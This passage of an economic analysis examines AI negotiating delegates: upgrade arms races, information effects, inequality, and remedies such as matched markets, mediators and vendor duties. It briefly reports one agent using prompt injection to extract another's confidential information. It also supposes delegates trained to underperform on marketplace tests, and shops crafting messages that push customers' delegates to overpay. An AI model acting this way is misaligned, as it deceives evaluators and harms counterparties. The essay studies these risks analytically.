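| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 78% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6% | 92.0% |

Full information reduced the total gain for nine of the ten models. The auction still paired the right buyers with the right sellers, and if every profitable pair had traded, they would have captured more than 99% of the possible gain. But sellers asked for more above their costs and most buyers bid further below their values, so many pairs failed to trade. In a bicycle auction, a seller who knows that the buyer would pay $100 might ask for $90, while a buyer who knows that the seller's cost is $60 might bid $70. They then fail to trade and lose the $40 surplus, as happens when two rigid programs meet.

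This experiment varied information, not capability, so it does not show that stronger models make markets worse. Two of Anthropic's models allow a rough comparison, since Opus is a more expensive tier than Sonnet. A market of Opus 5.5 delegates achieved 1 point more of the possible gain than a market of Sonnet 5 delegates with coarse information, but 28 points less with full information. If everyone in a full-information market upgraded from Sonnet to Opus, they could pay more for their delegates and complete fewer trades.

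The effect of full information depends on the market. When delegates exchanged two kinds of goods in conversation, full information lowered GPT-6 Sol's total from 97.7% of the maximum to 90.8% but raised GPT-6 Luna's from 68.9% to 79.0%. With ten kinds of goods, good exchanges were harder to find, so full information helped nine of the ten models and left Sol's total almost unchanged.

The two-goods market also shows that one side can gain less than the other loses. In markets that the researchers identified as giving the second delegate more room to benefit itself at the expense of the total, full information raised that delegate's gain by 11.1 percentage points of the maximum total when both ran on GPT-6 Sol, and lowered its counterpart's by 22.5. The bargaining itself destroyed value in these markets, whereas in the buying game the price moves money between the principals and the only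 waste is the cost of upgrading.

The value of information about a counterpart can also depend on whether the other side has similar information. In a further auction test with four models, Erdogan and colleagues varied which side knew the exact values and costs. Sellers' share of the gains rose when only they knew these and fell when only buyers did. When both sides knew them, the total gain fell for the GPT models and Grok but rose for Gemini. A principal might therefore feel pressure to buy data about the other side as well as a better delegate, although a larger share of a smaller total can be less money.

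### What weakens the pressure

Principals will not pay to avoid a loss they don't notice, and most people with weaker delegates in Project Deal seemed not to notice theirs. When Anthropic asked participants whether they would pay for an agent like theirs, 46% said yes, but the question was about having a delegate at all rather than paying extra for a better one.

Firms can more easily notice whether upgrading pays than individuals can. A shop that sells 10,000 copies of the same item can assign two models to its customers at random and compare the prices, while someone who sells one bicycle has nothing to compare. If only the shop discovers that upgrading pays, we get the "seller only" row of the buying game, where customers lose $2.68 each without knowing it. People who don't notice the effect of upgrading therefore avoid wasting money on it, but they are exposed to counterparts who measure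 their results. Some people may also buy the top-ranked model because they cannot judge how well any delegate bargains.

The top model in a general ranking may not be the best delegate. For example, Qwen's flagship was a poor seller, while a small Qwen model trained to bargain did better as a buyer than GPT-5.4. Principals are therefore under less pressure to buy the strongest general model, but under no less pressure to buy the best bargainer.

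The rules of the negotiation can matter more than the choice of model. Erdogan and colleagues also had delegates take turns offering a price for a single item. When Grok 4.7 negotiated against a copy of itself with full information and a limit of six messages, sellers got 98.7% of the surplus if they opened and 17.4% if the buyer did. With GPT-5.1 and a limit of two messages, sellers got 97.3% and 0.4%, because the second player could only accept or reject the first offer. Allowing six messages narrowed the gap, to 74.5% and 32.6%. A principal who can choose who opens, or use a marketplace that allows more replies, may gain more than one who pays for a better model.

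Many people may also prefer to keep control. In the chip-trading experiment, 44% of participants preferred an AI adviser that suggested moves, and only 19% preferred the delegate. An adviser also runs on a model, so its user might still want a stronger model. But players often changed or ignored the suggestions, which reduced their benefit.

Trading partners who deal with each other repeatedly can agree not to upgrade. Suppose a shop and its supplier make one deal a week, and each will upgrade permanently if the other does so first. In the $1 buying game, a seller who breaks the agreement gains $1.68 once and then loses $0.77 every week. If δ is her weekly discount factor, she keeps to the agreement as long as

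0.77δ / (1 − δ) ≥ 1.68

The agreement requires a discount factor (δ) of at least 0.69, although the buyer needs one of at least 0.54. Any established firm is far more patient than that, but strangers who trade once have no future deals to lose, so they have less reason to keep the agreement. Enforcement is difficult because a single high price is weak evidence that the other side has changed its model. The agreement would work better if the parties could see which model each delegate uses.

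### Short leads and repeated buying

According to Epoch AI (2026), a research organisation that tracks AI progress, the median model to lead its capability index stayed on top for about seven weeks. A principal might reasonably decide that such a brief advantage is not worth paying for, especially since the same ability may be available at a lower price a few months later.

But short leads can also increase spending, because they bring more upgrades to buy. Suppose a buyer makes one purchase a week, and having a newer model than the seller's saves him $2.45 each time. If the seller catches up after seven weeks, the upgrade saves him $17.15 in total. If she takes 26 weeks, it saves him $63.70. At $15 per upgrade, buying two a year costs $30, while buying one every seven weeks costs about $111. Both schedules save the buyer more than they cost as long as the seller lags behind. If upgrades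 cost more than $17.15 each, he would stop buying them for a seven-week lead. If the seller follows the same schedule as the buyer, neither gains an advantage, but both have to keep buying to avoid falling behind.

The example probably overstates how much each new leader is worth, because successive leaders on an index may differ much less than Haiku and Opus did. A subscriber to a service that always runs the vendor's newest model also doesn't have to buy each upgrade. For a company, testing may be the larger expense. A new model can bargain differently, so a purchasing department that changes models every seven weeks may need to check each time that its delegate still bargains well and keeps to its mandate.

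### Who can afford to keep up

A fixed charge favours principals who make many deals. If access to the stronger model costs $20 a month and saves a buyer $2.45 per purchase, he needs to make at least nine purchases a month to benefit. A shop that makes 1,000 sales a month pays two cents per sale for the same subscription and gains $2.68 on each. The shop upgrades and most of its customers sensibly do not, so every sale to one of those customers falls in the "seller only" row. This inequality can arise even when the customers aren't poor, because they trade less often than the shop.

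Differences in wealth can widen the capability gap between delegates. In *Agentic Inequality*, Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2026) define the title phrase as the disparities in power and outcomes that may arise when people have unequal access to AI agents. They distinguish between whether people can use an agent at all, how good the agent is and how many they can run. They argue that agents differ from earlier technologies because people can delegate whole tasks to many agents at once, and because those agents then compete directly with one another.

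The number of delegates can matter even if none of them is especially capable. A buyer with ten delegates can negotiate with ten bicycle sellers at once and walk away from nine. Having these alternatives strengthens the buyer's position with each seller, even if the delegates argue no better. Sharp and colleagues note that several limited agents can sometimes outperform a single better one, but that returns may fall sharply when the agents are very alike.

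They also divide quality into several parts, including reasoning, speed, reliability, disposition and access to outside tools. These parts may not improve together. Cheaper computing could give everyone a delegate that reasons well, while only some delegates have access to a database of recent prices. A principal can therefore be at a disadvantage even when both sides use the same model.

Sharp and colleagues expect wide access to basic agents but continued inequality in the most valuable uses. They also say agents could reduce existing disadvantages, for instance by comparing prices and flagging deceptive ones for ordinary consumers. NDTV Profit's *Can AI Get You A Better Deal?* reports a similar view from Vaccaro, who ran the prompt-writing competition. Vaccaro says such tools could give people who cannot afford a professional negotiator similar expertise, but could widen inequality if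 the most advanced systems remain mainly with wealthier people and organisations.

Both effects could occur at once. Someone who used to pay the asking price may save money with a basic delegate and still pay more than a neighbour with a premium one. The important comparison for her is with the price she would pay without a delegate, which depends partly on how capable the shop's delegate has become.

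### Baseline delegates for everyone

Proposals to reduce these disparities differ in how they affect the incentive to upgrade. The table shows what moving from Haiku to Opus would be worth under several rules, first before subtracting the cost of the upgrade and then using Anthropic's estimates.

| Rule | Value to the seller | Value to the buyer |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | $2.68 | $2.45 |
| Everyone gets Haiku free | $2.68 | $2.45 |
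| The marketplace matches delegates by tier | $0.23 | −$0.23 |
| The seller must give the buyer an equal delegate | $0.23 | No upgrade to buy |

Giving everyone a basic delegate would help people who would otherwise have none, but it would not make a better one any less valuable. A free delegate removes the incentive to buy one only if it is as good as any on sale. If everyone got Opus free, for example, nobody would pay for it, but principals would again compete to buy the strongest model as soon as a better one appeared.

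If many customers used the same baseline delegate, a shop could search in private for messages that persuade the delegate to overpay, and a message that worked for one customer's delegate might work on millions. The provider could reduce this risk by enforcing each customer's spending limit in software. It could also afford more testing than any individual customer, since the cost would be spread over many users.

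Free delegates are useful only where sellers agree to deal with them. Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026) describe in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* how online platforms use technical barriers and terms of service to block AI agents, including those acting for legitimate customers. In *Amazon v. Perplexity*, they write, a US court granted a preliminary injunction and is moving towards a standard under which an agent needs permission from the platform as well as the user. A shop with that power could require customers to bargain with its delegate themselves rather than through an agent.

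Pattison and colleagues propose a strong presumption that anyone entitled to use a service may do so through an authenticated agent. Platforms could still restrict agents to prevent concrete harms, but only by the least restrictive means. The presumption would stop a shop from keeping its advantage by excluding customers' delegates. It would not reduce the incentive to upgrade and might increase it, because a premium delegate is worth more when every shop has to admit it.

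### Matching delegates of similar ability

Matching delegates by ability reduces the incentive to upgrade. If a marketplace pairs Haiku with Haiku and Opus with Opus, a seller who upgrades to Opus faces buyers who also use Opus. Her expected price rises by only $0.23, so she would not pay $1 for the upgrade. A buyer would not upgrade even if it were free.

The pressure to buy a stronger delegate depends on how the marketplace matches users. If it separates Opus users from Haiku users, a buyer with Haiku can't make an offer on the one bicycle he wants when its seller uses Opus, so he might upgrade just to be able to bid. The marketplace could avoid this by keeping everyone in a single market and running both delegates in each negotiation on the same model.

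A matching scheme would also need to measure the right ability. General benchmarks would not capture the differences between vendors' bargaining profiles, and a vendor could train a delegate to do poorly in the marketplace's tests so that it meets weaker opponents. Equal ability does not guarantee an equal division either, since two copies of Qwen3-Max, or two of Grok 4.7, split the surplus very unevenly. Even between equally able delegates, one side can still have the advantage of a favourable role.

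The rule could require a firm with many customers to offer each of them a delegate equal to its own. An upgrade would then raise the firm's price by $0.23 instead of $2.68, and the firm would have to pay for two delegates. It would upgrade only if each delegate cost less than about 11 cents per deal, or if the better models created enough extra value to cover the rest of the cost. The customer would still need some assurance that a delegate supplied by the seller would act in the customer's interest.

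A single neutral mediator would go further, because neither side would have a delegate to upgrade. Erdogan and colleagues tested this with four models. Two copies of a model represented the sides, and a third proposed a trade meant to maximise their combined gains, which each side could accept or reject. With full information, the mediator achieved close to the largest possible total, but direct negotiation did better when information was limited, since the two sides could learn about each other as they talked.

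The mediator received the true values, which real principals would have reason to misstate. A seller who reported a cost of $80 for her bicycle instead of $60 might persuade a mediator to set a higher price. Principals might then pay for advice on what to report, and they would feel pressure to upgrade their adviser instead of their delegate.

### Duties on vendors

In October 2026, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic was consulting law firms about how lawyers represent a client in a negotiation while still respecting the other side. *AI ska förhandla din lön* (Colliander, 2026) relays this report and describes the problem as how a machine can be loyal to its client without running over the counterpart. According to NDTV Profit, Anthropic is looking at "negotiating norms" for agents whose users have conflicting interests, how often an agent should ask its user for guidance, and how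 it should judge whether another AI system is reliable without becoming too suspicious.

Norms of this kind would reduce the incentive to upgrade only if stronger models owe part of their advantage to tactics that the norms forbid. In one of Vaccaro's negotiations, an agent tried to extract confidential information from another by prompt injection, which means disguising an instruction as ordinary text. A ban on such tactics could make weaker delegates safer. If the ban removed two thirds of Opus's advantage on each side, Opus would be worth $0.89 to a seller and $0.82 to a buyer, and neither would pay $1 for it. If it removed only one third, both would still pay $1. No study has measured how much of a stronger model's advantage comes from such tactics rather than legitimate skill.

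Experience with lawyers suggests that rules of conduct will not be enough to remove the pressure to buy the strongest delegate. Lawyers already work under professional rules that limit what they can do to the other side, yet Ashenfelter, Bloom and Dahl found a strong incentive to hire them. A rule against deception still lets each side pay for better preparation and judgement.

A duty to disclose how well each model bargains would probably increase the pressure to buy the strongest delegate. People who learned that a weaker delegate had cost them $2.45 per purchase would have a reason to upgrade, which Project Deal's participants seemed to lack. Disclosure could still save some people money by showing that an expensive model sells poorly, or that the cheaper tier does equally well in the kind of deal they make. It would help most if the vendor also reported results against upgraded counterparts,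 because an upgrade can be worth much less once the other side has upgraded too, as it was for Liang and Xu's buyers.

Vendors also have a conflict of interest. In the $1 game, a company that sells delegates to both sides collects $2 per deal when both upgrade and nothing when neither does. It could avoid profiting from this by running both delegates on the same model whenever it serves both principals, which would reduce the value of upgrading to that of a matched market. But a principal who wanted an advantage could switch to a competitor that still sold one. A duty to use the same model for both sides would therefore have to apply to all vendors, probably by law, since an agreement among competitors not to sell better negotiators might violate competition rules.
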